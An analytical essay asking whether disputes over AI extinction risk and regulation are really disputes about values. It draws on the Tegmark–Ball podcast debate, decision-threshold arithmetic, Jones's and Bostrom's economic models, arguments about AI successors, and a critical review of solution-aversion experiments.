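# Do Disagreements About AI Risk and Alignment Hide Disagreements About Values?

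## How a dispute about facts can hide a dispute about values

People who argue about the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) usually argue about both facts and policy. The factual questions are how likely advanced AI is to cause a catastrophe and how hard it will be to get AI systems to pursue the goals and respect the limits that people intend, which is called alignment. The policy question is whether governments should halt the development of the most powerful systems, license it, pay for more research or mostly leave the developers alone. People who see more danger often want stronger measures. An innocent explanation is that anyone who expects more harm will want more protection. But people's views on policy could also influence their beliefs about the danger. Someone who dreads government control of computing has a reason to hope that the danger is small, and someone who wants the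 AI companies stopped has a reason to find it large. In that case, what sounds like a dispute about probabilities is at least partly about values, meaning what is good, fair or worth making sacrifices for.

A debate from November 2025 contains both a dispute about facts and a dispute about values. In *Max Tegmark vs. Dean Ball*, Liron Shapira asked two guests on his podcast whether governments should ban superintelligence, AI that far outperforms people at essentially all mental work. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor, co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which had just called for such a ban until there is broad scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. Dean Ball, who had helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, opposed the ban. Shapira asked both how likely it was that, without further regulation, things would end in a runaway superintelligence that nobody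 could control, and Ball said 0.01% "or something like that", while Tegmark said over 90%.

That is a gap of about nine thousand to one. Ball himself most feared tyranny, in which a small group would control the decisive technology and a large underclass would have little say over its own life. He thought licensing AI would make that future substantially more likely.

### Seriousness, tractability and remedy

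The two men were judging three different things. The seriousness of a problem is how likely it is and how much harm it would do. Its tractability is how far people can solve it with the effort and time available. The remedy is what people think should be done about it, such as regulation, a halt to development or more research.

Tegmark's figure shows how easily the three are confused. It is largely an estimate of tractability, though it sounds like a measure of seriousness. He based it on a calculation by his research group, in which a popular scheme for controlling a superintelligence failed 92% of the time under the group's most optimistic assumptions. The figure also depends on the remedy, because it assumes that governments do nothing. Tegmark said he was otherwise "quite optimistic", partly because he did not expect China to allow a race towards something it could not control.

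Ball takes the dangers of AI more seriously than his figure of 0.01% suggests. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him at length, he thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within twenty years and regards AI-assisted bioweapon research as an obvious threat. In the debate he accepted that lawsuits after the fact cannot deal with disasters on that scale, but he disputed where the rules should apply. He would require companies that synthesise genetic material to screen their orders, and would not regulate the AI model itself. So a person can take a danger seriously and still reject the remedy favoured by those best known for warning about it.

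Agreement on a remedy can also hide differences. According to Tegmark, people signed his institute's statement for very different reasons. Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, saw loss of control as a threat to national security. Steve Bannon and Bernie Sanders, who agree on little else, objected to workers living on handouts, and religious leaders objected on grounds of human dignity. We can't infer from their signatures that they agree on how likely the risks are.

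### Five kinds of premise

Breaking two people's arguments into premises and classifying each premise by the kind of claim it is helps show what divides them. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2025) uses five kinds: current facts, forecasts, causes, definitions and values. The examples below are lightly edited from the debate between Tegmark and Ball.

| Kind of premise | Example | What can move it |
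|---|---|---|
| Current fact | US law already lets people sue a company whose chatbot has injured them | Checking |
| Forecast | By about 2030 an AI system will be better at coding and legal reasoning than any human | Better evidence, or waiting |
| Cause | Licensing AI makes rule by a small elite likelier | Tests, and experience with similar policies |
| Definition | A permanent dictatorship counts as "doom" | Agreeing on a meaning, or using two words |
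| Value | Keeping humans in charge is worth giving up faster progress | Moral argument, bargaining, political settlement |

The last column shows why the classification is useful in practice. Koçak and colleagues point out that more information is unlikely to bring people closer to agreement when they differ in values, and that bargaining over a question someone could look up is a waste of effort.

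The table shows that people can disagree about a remedy without disagreeing about values. Much of Ball's case against licensing consists of predictions. He expects that a licensing body would look beyond extinction risk, that established industries and unions would use it to block models that threaten jobs, and that its rules would write today's mistaken assumptions into law. He said he would oppose a law requiring the Supreme Court to vote in public on whether each new model was likely to take over the world, but he would not worry about the verdicts. He distrusts a broader mandate in the hands of interested parties. Tegmark thinks drug regulation shows that regulators don't behave this way, and evidence could in principle settle that disagreement.

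### How values get in

Values enter a dispute most straightforwardly when people openly give different weights to the same outcomes. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson separated disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* repeats his example of a boy called John, whose mother does not want him to play football because it is dangerous. John agrees that it is dangerous but wants to play anyway. Injury statistics will not settle their disagreement, because they already agree about the danger.

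Nick Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) gives a parallel example about AI. Bostrom counts only the interests of people now alive. Suppose they have 40 years left on average without superintelligence and 1,400 years with it, thanks to better medicine. Suppose also that launching it has a probability *x* of immediately killing everyone. Launching then raises life expectancy if (1 − *x*) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true whenever *x* is below about 97%. Someone who also counts all the generations that might otherwise live will see far more at stake in extinction and may refuse a risk of 1%. These two people can agree exactly on *x* and still disagree about launching. They could also disagree about the 1,400 years, but that would be a factual dispute about medicine. They need to argue about how much weight to give future generations, or strike a bargain. Better forecasts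 of *x* will help only if the new estimate crosses the maximum risk one of them would accept.

Values can also covertly influence what people believe. Psychologists call it motivated reasoning when people judge evidence by whether they want its conclusion to be true. One form is solution aversion, in which people believe less in a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy. Experimenters can test for it by changing the remedy while keeping the problem the same. Ball's dislike of licensing could have lowered his estimate. Tegmark helps to run an organisation that campaigns for a ban, which could have raised his. The transcript doesn't show that either happened. According to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*, a repost of the debate, Ball later said he had made up his number on the spot because he considers the concept unserious. That is a reason not to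 rely on the number, which reflects his opinion of the question more than his forecast.

The sensible response to this kind of bias is to correct the person's estimate, either by asking for it before anyone mentions a policy or by asking whether the same evidence would have been good enough had it pointed the other way. Weighing and bargaining are the wrong response, because the person would not stand by the estimate if the remedy were different.

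But values can influence a judgement of fact without biasing it. Heather Douglas, in *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, compares hospitals with courts. An emergency room accepts many false alarms to avoid missing a heart attack, while a court lets some guilty people go to avoid convicting innocent ones. Both are right to consider how much harm each kind of error would do. By the same reasoning, a person can legitimately use their values to set a threshold for action, as in "a 5% risk is enough to stop". But someone who says "it must be under 1%, because otherwise we would have to stop" is biased, since they are basing their estimate of the risk on what they would have to do about it.

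In practice, the line between facts and values is harder to draw than those two sentences suggest. Douglas argues that even if experts report only probabilities and leave the thresholds to others, they must still decide whether an estimate is reliable enough to report, and that this decision also depends on which mistake would be worse. She still holds that evidence and values are different in kind, even where one judgement draws on both.

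The last way a dispute about facts can hide a dispute about values is through definitions. Sometimes people are only confused about what a term means. Duncan Sabien's *Double Crux* retells a story about CIA analysts in the 1950s who had all agreed to write "serious possibility" in a report, but turned out to mean anything from 20% to 80% by it. Asking for numbers was enough to expose the confusion. Other definitions contain a value judgement. When Shapira asked for the odds of doom, Ball checked whether he meant human extinction. Shapira said that half of humanity dying and the rest going back to the caves would count. Tegmark then asked, "Would a permanent 1984 also count?" Nobody settled the point. Ball gave his 0.01% for AI systems taking control of the world and killing large numbers of people, while Tegmark gave his 90% for humans losing control. A future in which people lose control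 and survive fits Tegmark's description but not Ball's.

The definition of doom matters a good deal here, because Ball went on to call his own nightmare, with its small ruling group and powerless underclass, "very likely". If that outcome were permanent, it would be hard to distinguish from Tegmark's 1984. Much of the nine-thousand-fold gap might therefore close if doom were defined widely enough to include both. The disagreement about the remedy would get worse, however, since Ball thinks licensing helps to bring about this kind of doom. Clarifying terms is the right response to a dispute over definitions, but it may only reveal a dispute about values, namely whether lasting tyranny belongs in the same class as extinction.

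Even a count can depend on such choices. Daniel Sarewitz (2004), in *How science makes environmental controversies worse*, gives the example of the 2000 US presidential election, which was decided by a certified margin of 537 votes in Florida. More than 175,000 ballots were not counted because they seemed to show too many votes or none. In an unofficial recount, either candidate could have won, depending on the criteria for a valid ballot. Determining who had more votes required deciding whether to count what voters had marked or what they had evidently meant.

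### Cruxes

A claim is a crux for someone if changing their mind about it would also change their conclusion. Sabien gives the example of someone who supports school dress codes because they think the codes reduce distraction and soften class differences. If this person learned that dress codes do neither, they might drop their support, or they might discover that they had other reasons all along. When someone keeps a conclusion after giving up their stated reason for it, that reason was not the crux.

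An empirical crux is about what is true, what causes what, or what will happen, while a value crux is about what is good, fair or worth the sacrifice. Suppose Anna and Ben disagree about a proposed ten-year halt to AI development. Anna supports it because she expects researchers to use the time to make progress on alignment. She would stop supporting it if she became convinced that they can learn little without building more powerful systems, as Ball argues, so her crux is empirical. Ben opposes the halt because many people now alive would die waiting for cures. He already accepts everything Anna says about alignment research, so more evidence for her view of it would not persuade him. He would change sides only if he came to care as much about future generations as about the living, so his crux is about values.

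Real cruxes are often more complicated. *A taxonomy of Cruxes* describes conjunctive cruxes, in which someone would change their mind only if two or more claims changed together. Some cruxes also work in only one direction. For example, learning that a project would bankrupt a firm is enough to reject it, but learning that it would not is no reason to go ahead. Both complications are relevant to the debate. Shapira suggested that the real crux was what each man expected to happen without new policy. Ball said it was whether a company must get approval from some official body before building superintelligence.

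One way to find out who was right is to imagine Ball raising his estimate to 20%. If he then supported licensing, Shapira would have found the crux. If he still refused because he expected the licensing body to be captured or to make AI less safe, the crux would be a causal claim about government. If he refused even on the assumption that licensing would work as designed, the crux would be a value, perhaps the freedom to build things. Most of what Ball said suggests that the crux is the claim about government, probably together with the odds. But he also said that people should be free to release new technology so long as they are not reckless or grossly negligent, which is at least partly a principle.

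A few cruxes can't be sorted into disputes about facts and disputes about values. Ball wanted a mechanical account of how extinction would come about and put a high burden of proof on any top-down regulator, while Tegmark put the burden on the companies. *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates* gives differences like this one, over what sort of argument should count, their own category. Where to place the burden of proof depends partly on how knowledge works and partly, as in the emergency room, on which error does more harm.

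### What would count as evidence

The claim that AI disputes are "really about values" can mean two things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the other. The first is that people would still disagree about policy even if they agreed on the facts. Stevenson's test checks this directly by settling or stipulating the facts and seeing what disagreement remains. If people who accept the same estimates of the risk and of the effects of a halt still disagree about whether to have one, the claim is right to that extent, but if they no longer disagree, the dispute was about facts.

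The bolder meaning is that values produce the disagreement about facts. This would be more plausible if people changed their estimates of the danger when only the proposed remedy had changed, or if they kept their estimates and found new reasons after their stated ones were refuted. It would be less plausible if people with the same values and politics gave widely different estimates, or if people revised their estimates in response to new evidence and changed their opinions on policy afterwards. Beliefs that are inconvenient for their holders also count against it. Ball's belief in the bioweapons threat is a modest example, since denying the threat would make it easier to oppose model-level regulation.

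Sarewitz's argument is better read as support for the weaker claim than for the bolder one. He holds that nature is complicated enough for each side of an environmental controversy to find legitimate facts that suit its values, and that politics has to settle the value dispute before science can help. On that account, both sides may have their facts right but have chosen to care about different ones, which is not the same as believing something false because it is convenient.

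A correlation between high estimates of AI risk and support for strict measures is weak evidence that people's values shape their estimates. It would be expected if dislike of regulation lowered people's estimates, but it would be equally expected if people reasoned soundly from the danger to the remedy, or took both opinions from the same friends and reading.

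## Calculating how far values alone can divide people who agree on the odds

Some arithmetic shows how much of a policy dispute values could explain if everyone agreed on the odds. Suppose a catastrophe has probability *p* and would cause a loss *L*. A remedy would remove a share *r* of the risk at a cost *C*, in the same units as *L*. Without the remedy the expected loss is *p* × *L*, and the remedy saves a share *r* of that. It is therefore worth having when

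*p* × *r* × *L* > *C*

Dividing both sides by *r* × *L* gives the threshold, the probability above which the remedy is worth its cost:

*p*\* = *C* / (*r* × *L*)

Doctors reason in the same way about whether to treat a patient who may have a disease. Because a doctor can also order a test, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) derives two thresholds for the probability of disease. The doctor should do nothing if the probability is below the lower threshold, test first if it is between the two, and treat at once if it is above the upper one. For AI, the best policy in the middle range would be to gather better evidence before deciding on anything drastic.

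Suppose the remedy costs 2 and halves the risk, so *C* is 2 and *r* is 0.5. Someone who puts the loss at 100 has a threshold of 2 / (0.5 × 100), or 4%. Someone who puts it at 1,000 has a threshold of 0.4%. If both put the probability at 1%, the first expects the remedy to save 0.5 and rejects it, while the second expects it to save 5 and wants it. They disagree at any shared probability between 0.4% and 4%. Outside that range they make the same choice despite their different values, so both reject the remedy at 0.1% and both want it at 10%.

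Disagreement about the odds can easily be wider than such a band. In a forecasting project that brought together AI sceptics and worried experts, the sceptics' typical estimate was 0.12% and the worried experts' was 20%. A person at 0.12% would support this remedy only if *L* were above about 3,333, which is more than even the higher of the two valuations. A person at 20% needs *L* to be only a little over 20, so they support the remedy on either valuation. Swapping their values would therefore change neither position. Values could cancel out the gap in the odds only if the sceptic considered the catastrophe about 167 times as bad as the worried person does.

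People can also value the remedy's cost differently. If the person who puts the loss at 100 thinks the remedy costs 20, because it restricts freedoms that the other person cares little about, the threshold rises to 40%. With two tenfold differences in values, the two people's thresholds are now 0.4% and 40%, so they could share the worried camp's estimate of 20% and still disagree about whether the remedy is worthwhile.

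The share *r*, on the other hand, is a factual matter, and it can be zero or negative. Bostrom lists several ways a pause in AI development could backfire. Work might move to less scrupulous developers, or hardware might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances explosively when it ends. If such effects outweigh the benefits, no probability is high enough to justify the pause, and a larger *L* strengthens the case against it. Two people can therefore agree on the odds, on how bad extinction would be and on what a pause would cost, and still disagree about whether to pause because they predict different effects from it.

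### What a policy position reveals

The same arithmetic limits what we can learn from someone's support for a policy. Suppose a person would give up at most 5 units to halve the risk. Then *p* × *L* must be 10 for that person, but we can't tell how likely they think the loss is or how bad they think it would be. They could see a 10% chance of losing 100 units or a 1% chance of losing 1,000.

Decision theorists call a version of this difficulty the problem of state-dependent utility. They traditionally infer beliefs from bets, assuming that people bet on the outcome they think more likely. This fails when the value of money depends on which outcome occurs. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, imagines an expert who is sure that a certain candidate will win an election but considers this such a disaster that she would not care about any winnings afterwards, so anyone who infers her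 forecast from her bets will get it wrong.

The main example is a surgeon, Mr Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure or kill her. Suppose he thinks it has a 50% chance of failing. Money is worth its face value to him if she lives, but only the square root of that if she dies. With a prize of 100, a bet on her death is worth 0.5 × √100, or 5. A bet on an event that has a 10% probability and can happen only if she lives is worth 0.1 × 100, or 10. He prefers the second bet, as if he thought a 10% event was more likely than a 50% one. With a prize of 9, the bets are worth 1.5 and 0.9, so he prefers the first, even though his beliefs haven't changed.

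Human extinction from AI is an extreme case, because a bet that pays out after everyone has died is worth nothing to the winner. Refusing to bet on it is therefore poor evidence that someone thinks it unlikely.

Baccelli argues that any complete solution has to consider preferences beyond those that people reveal in their choices. For a dispute about AI, this suggests asking each side what they think the probability is and how high it would have to be for them to support the remedy. If two people give the same probability and different thresholds, their difference lies in *L*, *C* or *r*, and asking them to assume that the remedy works as intended removes most of the difference in *r*. If they give the same threshold and different probabilities, they should argue about the evidence. The weakness of this method is that answers to hypothetical questions don't show what a person is ready to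 act on. Economists like bets partly because they do show this.

### How much risk is economic growth worth?

The losses of 100 and 1,000 were made up. One way to get more realistic numbers is to start from what people will pay to stay alive. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a constant annual risk of killing everyone. Society has to decide how long to run it.

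Another year with the AI brings 10% more consumption and a small chance of losing everything. To compare the gain with the risk, Jones uses American figures that value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times what an average person consumes in a year. At a risk of 1% a year, the expected loss is 6% of a year's consumption, which is less than the 10% gain, so society should keep the AI running. At 2%, the loss is 12%, and society should shut it down immediately.

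At an extinction risk of 1% a year, society should still stop running the AI at some point. As people get richer, more consumption does less for them and staying alive to enjoy it matters more. Once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, the risk is no longer worth taking. How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which Jones measures with γ, the curvature of utility. When γ is 1, every doubling of consumption improves life by the same amount. Society should then run the AI for 40 years, which makes everyone 55 times as rich and carries a total extinction risk of about 33%. When γ is 2, there is a ceiling on how good consumption can make life, and society should stop after 4.5 years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%. When γ is 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, at a total risk of 2%.

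So people who agree that the risk is 1% a year can still disagree about whether to accept a one-in-three chance of extinction or only one in fifty. If they all came to believe the risk was 2% a year, they would all want to stop immediately, and the difference in their values would no longer affect their choice. Jones admits that he made up both annual risks, and the result depends heavily on them.

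His second model instead has a single gamble, in which the AI either kills everyone immediately, with some probability, or benefits people from then on. He calculates the highest risk at which adopting the AI is still worthwhile. This applies the threshold rule to giving up the AI altogether, which removes the whole risk, so *r* is 1. *C* is the benefit forgone, and *L* is the whole value of the future with successful AI. Without AI, Jones assumes growth of 2% a year and a life expectancy of 100 years. Halving the death rate raises life expectancy to 200.

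| Curvature (γ) | 10% growth | 10% growth and half the death rate | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35.0% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

People in the same column expect the same things from AI and differ only in how they value consumption, which changes the acceptable risk by a factor of 18 in the first column. People in the same row share the same values but differ in their forecasts. With γ at 2, a person who expects AI to halve the death rate will accept about six times as much risk as one who expects only faster growth.

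Infinite consumption is worth so little because, with γ at 2, Jones's figures put the value of life today at 6, and no amount of consumption can raise it above 7. If the alternative were to stay at 6 forever, infinite consumption would justify a risk of one in seven. But ordinary growth would deliver half of that gain anyway, once later benefits are discounted, which brings the acceptable risk down to one in fourteen, or 7.1%. The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer life, which Jones describes as "in the same units" as the risk of extinction.

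Giving more weight to the future can lower or raise the acceptable risk, depending on how AI affects the death rate. With infinite consumption and γ at 2, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not change the death rate. If AI halves the death rate, the lower discount rate raises the acceptable risk from 30.4% to 91.2%, because future generations would live longer too. That result depends on another value judgement, that a 10% chance of extinction is no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population, since each person's chance of dying is the same. Jones acknowledges that many people would consider extinction worse, and that this could lower the acceptable risks.

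Some remedies are cheap enough that these differences in values don't matter. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones calculates that people would pay about $100,000 each to avoid a 1% risk of death. In most of the scenarios he considers, this justifies spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk, even for someone who gives no weight to future generations. So a dispute over a research budget is less likely than a dispute over a permanent ban to be about how much future generations matter.

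### Future generations and people now alive

The largest values of *L* come from counting everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom estimates that our local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars and that each could support 10 billion people, so every second of delay in settling it loses more than 10 trillion potential lives. He nevertheless concludes that safety matters more than speed, because galaxies last for billions of years. A delay of a few decades wastes only a tiny part of what is possible, while extinction wastes all of it. For a utilitarian who wants as many happy lives as possible, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. At that rate, a ten-year halt is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, so almost any estimate of the danger would justify the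 halt, provided that it helps at all.

The main reply is that people who never come into existence are not deprived of anything. Bostrom's 2003 paper already considers this "person-affecting" view, on which extinction is bad because of what it does to people who exist. If those people have no prospect of radically longer lives, extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of them, a harm in the same range as poverty, hunger and disease. If advanced technology could greatly extend their lives, they would lose more from extinction, but also more from delaying the technology, because many of them would die before it arrived.

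Bostrom's 2026 paper develops that second possibility. About 170,000 people die every day, or some 62 million for each year of delay. He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who is considering a dangerous operation. The patient may do well to wait for a better surgeon, but not for very long. When Bostrom assumes that safety research reduces the risk over time, the best delay is usually less than ten years. An early launch is best if the research is very fast, because the risk soon becomes low, or very slow, because waiting achieves little. He often finds it best to develop the technology quickly and then pause for months or a few years before deploying it, because researchers learn most once they can study the actual system.

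A common objection is that people don't simply maximise their life expectancy. Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining years and dying at once, and adding this caution to his model makes the best delays somewhat longer. The medical forecast matters more. In his simplest calculation, launching raises life expectancy at any risk below 97%, but only because he assumes success would bring 1,400 further years. If it brought 60, the limit would be 33%. He also says the paper leaves out the interests of possible future people and so does not determine which timeline would be best overall.

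In *Full speed ahead*, Olle Häggström calls the case for acceleration abhorrent in present circumstances. He is 58 and worries that AI will kill him before he reaches 65. Bostrom's calculation already includes that kind of concern, so the two seem to disagree at least partly about the odds.

People who share these values can still have different interests. On Bostrom's account, the old, the sick and the poor have more to gain from an early launch and less to lose. Jones likewise expects people on low incomes to accept more risk for a higher standard of living. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* adds that selfish actors should take bigger gambles than would be best for humanity. Sharing safety techniques may therefore not always reduce the overall risk, presumably because such actors would launch sooner if their systems were safer.

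### Would AI successors be a loss?

Matthew Barnett accepts that future beings matter but denies that AI takeover would waste the future. In *The standard case for delaying AI*, he contrasts a takeover with an asteroid that destroys all complex life. After a takeover, civilisation could continue and spread through space without humans. Utilitarians are supposed to care about wellbeing whatever kind of being enjoys it, so Barnett suspects that those who equate the two disasters are really attached to the human species. He thinks the death of everyone now alive would be terrible, but he weighs it against the medical progress they would lose through delay. He thinks acceleration is better for them if the risk of extinction is fairly low, say below 15%.

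His argument fits into the earlier example. Suppose the loss to people now alive is 100 and the future after them is worth 900. If AI successors would preserve none of that future value, *L* is 1,000 and the threshold is 0.4%. If they would preserve all of it, *L* is 100 and the threshold is 4%.

Commenters on Barnett's post replied that he had assumed the crucial point, since AIs may have no moral value. Barnett answered that an AI civilisation could also be better than ours. They disagree partly about what AIs will be like, including whether they will be conscious and what they will want. But one commenter said he valued the continuation of human civilisation over an AI civilisation that had killed everyone, and discoveries about machine consciousness might not change his mind.

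Robin Hanson, an economist and former AI researcher, defends AI successors on different grounds. In *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (Quillette, 2023), he argues that humans now pass down their traits mainly through culture, and that AIs trained on our culture will be our descendants because they will inherit our humour, love of art, laws and markets. He compares fearing them for their strangeness to forbidding people to leave Earth because their descendants in space might one day outnumber those who stayed behind.

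Hanson also claims that the best single explanation for differences of opinion about AI risk is that "some of us 'other' the AIs more", a view Joe Carlsmith quotes in *Does AI risk "other" the AIs?*. Carlsmith replies that some differences are good reasons for fear. He argues that it is not prejudice to want to keep power from a man who likes to murder, and that liberal tolerance has never required giving such a man power. He also thinks Hanson is too quick to infer that AIs will share human values from the premise that they will be trained to fit into the human economy.

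Hanson also argues that human values have changed greatly over the centuries and will keep changing without AI, so our human descendants may come to seem as alien as machines. Carlsmith takes this argument more seriously. He answers that if this drift led to a future that we would find worthless even on reflection, that would be a reason to steer it. But he is uncomfortable with the idea of controlling what later generations value, and thinks people who work on alignment should be too.

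Hanson's case also shows why motives are hard to infer. In the same article he says that AIs are far from being able or inclined to kill everyone. He therefore has a low *p* as well as a low *L*, and either could explain his opposition to strict regulation.

### Liberty against precaution

Hanson's third reason for opposition is that restraint holds back progress. He believes that fear has held back nuclear energy, genetic engineering and financial innovation, and that with fewer restrictions the world would have had a few more accidents but been better overall. Others care less about lost progress than about the power needed to enforce a ban. Bostrom warns that a pause might require a strong control apparatus and push the world towards totalitarianism.

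The best argument for precaution is that extinction is irreversible, whereas people can repeal a bad regulation. Jones cites work by Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman showing that it can be best to delay a transformative technology when some of its harms cannot be undone. But restrictions can become permanent too. Bostrom's list includes a short moratorium that becomes a lasting ban, and a totalitarian state might be harder to remove than a ban.

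Suppose someone considers lasting tyranny exactly as bad as extinction, assigns a loss of 100 to each, and expects a halt to raise the chance of tyranny by 10 percentage points. Ignoring the halt's other downsides, *C* is 10. If the halt would remove half the risk of extinction, the threshold is 20%. If the person expected an increase of only one percentage point, the threshold would be 2%. If they expected an increase of more than 50 points, it would exceed 100%, and no risk of extinction would justify the halt. Someone who says "I would oppose this whatever the odds" may therefore be relying on either a forecast about governments or a principle. To find out which, one has to ask how likely the person thinks tyranny is and, separately, how bad they think it would be compared with extinction.

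## Changing the remedy to see whether belief in the problem changes

Asking people separately for their probability and their threshold works only if the probability is their honest reading of the evidence. In the threshold formula, disliking a remedy should raise its cost *C* without changing the probability *p*, but with solution aversion, *p* falls as well.

To test whether a proposed remedy affects belief in the problem, an experimenter gives everyone the same evidence and randomly assigns each person a remedy to read about. The groups should then have similar politics, knowledge and friends, so if one group believes in the problem much less than another, the remedy is probably the reason.

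Dan Kahan, a Yale law professor who studies how cultural values affect perceptions of risk, ran an early version of this test with several colleagues. Their *Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization*, first circulated in 2012, covers 1,500 people in the United States and 1,500 in England. Everyone judged the same scientific information about climate change, but some had first read about geoengineering (large-scale technical intervention in the climate) and others about stricter limits on emissions. People with opposed cultural values disagreed less about the science if they had read about geoengineering. They were also slightly more concerned about climate change than a control group, although one might expect a technical fix to make people complacent.

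### Campbell and Kay's four studies

Campbell and Kay (2014) named the effect in *Solution Aversion*. They suspected that many Republicans doubt climate science more because they dislike the remedies that usually come with it than because they fear the problem itself. Study 1, with 189 people, found a pattern that fits, but it was correlational and could not show which attitude came first.

Larger surveys have the same difficulty. Van Boven, Ehret and Sherman (2018) asked people about either a carbon tax or a cap-and-trade scheme, which limits total emissions and lets firms trade permits. Belief in climate change predicted support for the policy among Democrats, and more strongly among Republicans. Sceptics may oppose the policy because they see no need for it, but Van Boven and colleagues acknowledged that opposition to the policy could equally be reducing belief.

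Study 2 was an experiment with 121 people, only 40 of them Republicans. They read that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century. Some then read about a remedy based on government regulation, such as a tax on carbon emissions, and the rest read about a free-market remedy, such as innovative green technology.

Writers quote two different pairs of percentages from this experiment. Duke Today's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions*, an account from the researchers' own university, reports that 22% of Republicans who read about regulation expected temperatures to rise at least as much as the statement had claimed, compared with 55% of those who read about green technology. In Bangor Daily News' *Why free marketeers don't accept climate science* (2014), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein gives 17% and 64%, which he describes as the shares who agreed with the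 Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research. But that measure also included the claim that humans can fix the problem.

It therefore mixes how serious the problem is with whether it can be solved. Someone who has just read about promising green technology has a good reason to think climate change can be fixed, and may agree with the combined claim for that reason alone. The temperature question is better but still imperfect, because a person who expects a carbon tax to pass and work should predict less warming than someone who expects no action. Probably few of the Republicans reasoned like this, but asking how much temperatures would rise *if governments did nothing* would have removed the doubt.

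Democrats were equally likely to believe the temperature estimate whichever remedy they read about, which would make sense if they had no strong objection to either.

Study 3 avoided party differences by recruiting only Republicans, 120 of them, and asked about air pollution. Beliefs depended most on the remedy among participants with the strongest free-market commitments. They were especially likely to accept the American Lung Association's warnings when the proposed policy suited those commitments. This supports Campbell and Kay's explanation more directly than a difference between parties does, because it links the change in belief to the value that the remedy conflicts with.

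In Study 4, just under 200 people considered the problem of violent home break-ins, with either looser or tighter gun laws as the remedy. Supporters of gun control thought break-ins were less of a problem when the remedy was looser gun laws. So liberals can show the effect too, which is mainly what the study was run to test. But supporters of gun rights did not shift. If people generally play down a problem when they dislike its remedy, gun-rights supporters should have played down break-ins when the remedy was tighter gun laws. Campbell told Duke Today that people in general deny facts that threaten their ideologies, "left, right or center", but Study 4 found this only on the left.

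### How much can forty Republicans show?

Only one split of the 40 Republicans fits all four published percentages: 18 read about regulation and 22 about green technology. The 22% is therefore 4 of the 18, and the 55% is 12 of the 22.

The gap was 32 percentage points, and with groups of this size it had to reach about 31 to be statistically significant on a standard test. Its 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 4 points to 61, so the true effect could be very small or very large. If two more of the 18 had accepted the temperature estimate, the gap would have been 21 points, which is not statistically significant. On the other measure, the counts were 3 out of 18 and 14 out of 22. That difference is harder to attribute to chance, but that measure includes tractability.

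Small experiments also tend to exaggerate the effects they find. Suppose the true gap is 10 points. An experiment with 20 people in each group would get a significant result only about one time in ten, and only if it measured a gap of at least 30 points. A large gap in a sample this small is therefore likely to shrink when someone repeats the experiment, even if the effect is real.

Study 2 has another limitation that a bigger sample would not fix. It compared two remedies only with each other, so we can't tell whether regulation made Republicans more sceptical or green technology made them less so. Only the first effect is solution aversion in the strict sense.

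The early coverage was more confident than these numbers justify. Sunstein called the result "powerful evidence" that many climate sceptics are really hostile to costly regulation. Physics Today's *Journalists examine the solution aversion response to climate science* quotes a Newsmax headline that research had revealed the "root of GOP aversion to climate science". According to Duke Today, the researchers said larger samples and more specific methods would give a clearer picture.

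### What later experiments add

Twelve years later, no one appears to have published a direct replication of any of the three experiments, meaning a new study that uses the same materials and measures on a fresh sample. Researchers have since tested related claims, and their results mostly suggest a smaller effect than the original experiments found.

The usual effect of short messages can help us judge whether a gap of 32 points is plausible. *Influencing climate change attitudes in the United States* (Rode, Dent and colleagues, 2021) combined 76 experiments with about 76,000 participants. It measured effects in standard deviations so that results from different questionnaires could be compared. Messages meant to increase belief or concern had an average effect of 0.08, about enough to raise agreement from 50% to 53%. Messages meant to create doubt had a larger effect of 0.29 in the other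 direction. The average across all messages, including those that presented both sides, was 0.03, which could not be distinguished from zero.

The temperature result in Study 2 converts to about 0.8 on the same scale, ten times the average effect of a message meant to persuade. It is also about twice the 0.39 gap that Rode and colleagues estimated between messages meant to increase belief and messages meant to reduce it. This doesn't refute Campbell and Kay, because the 76 experiments covered all kinds of messages, from appeals to religion to reports of scientific consensus, and each had to include a control group that received no climate message. A disliked remedy might have an unusually large effect. But anyone planning a new experiment should expect an effect much closer to 0.1 than to 0.8.

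Rode and colleagues also found that conservatives responded to the persuasive messages about as much as liberals did, with average effects of 0.07 for conservatives and 0.09 for liberals. One would expect motivated reasoning to make conservatives more resistant, but Rode and colleagues warn that liberals may have had little room to change because most were already convinced. The messages had an average effect of 0.12 on belief that climate change is happening and only 0.01 on support for climate policy. Perhaps the belief was not the crux for many of these people, although such a small change in belief might not have changed anyone's policy views even if it was.

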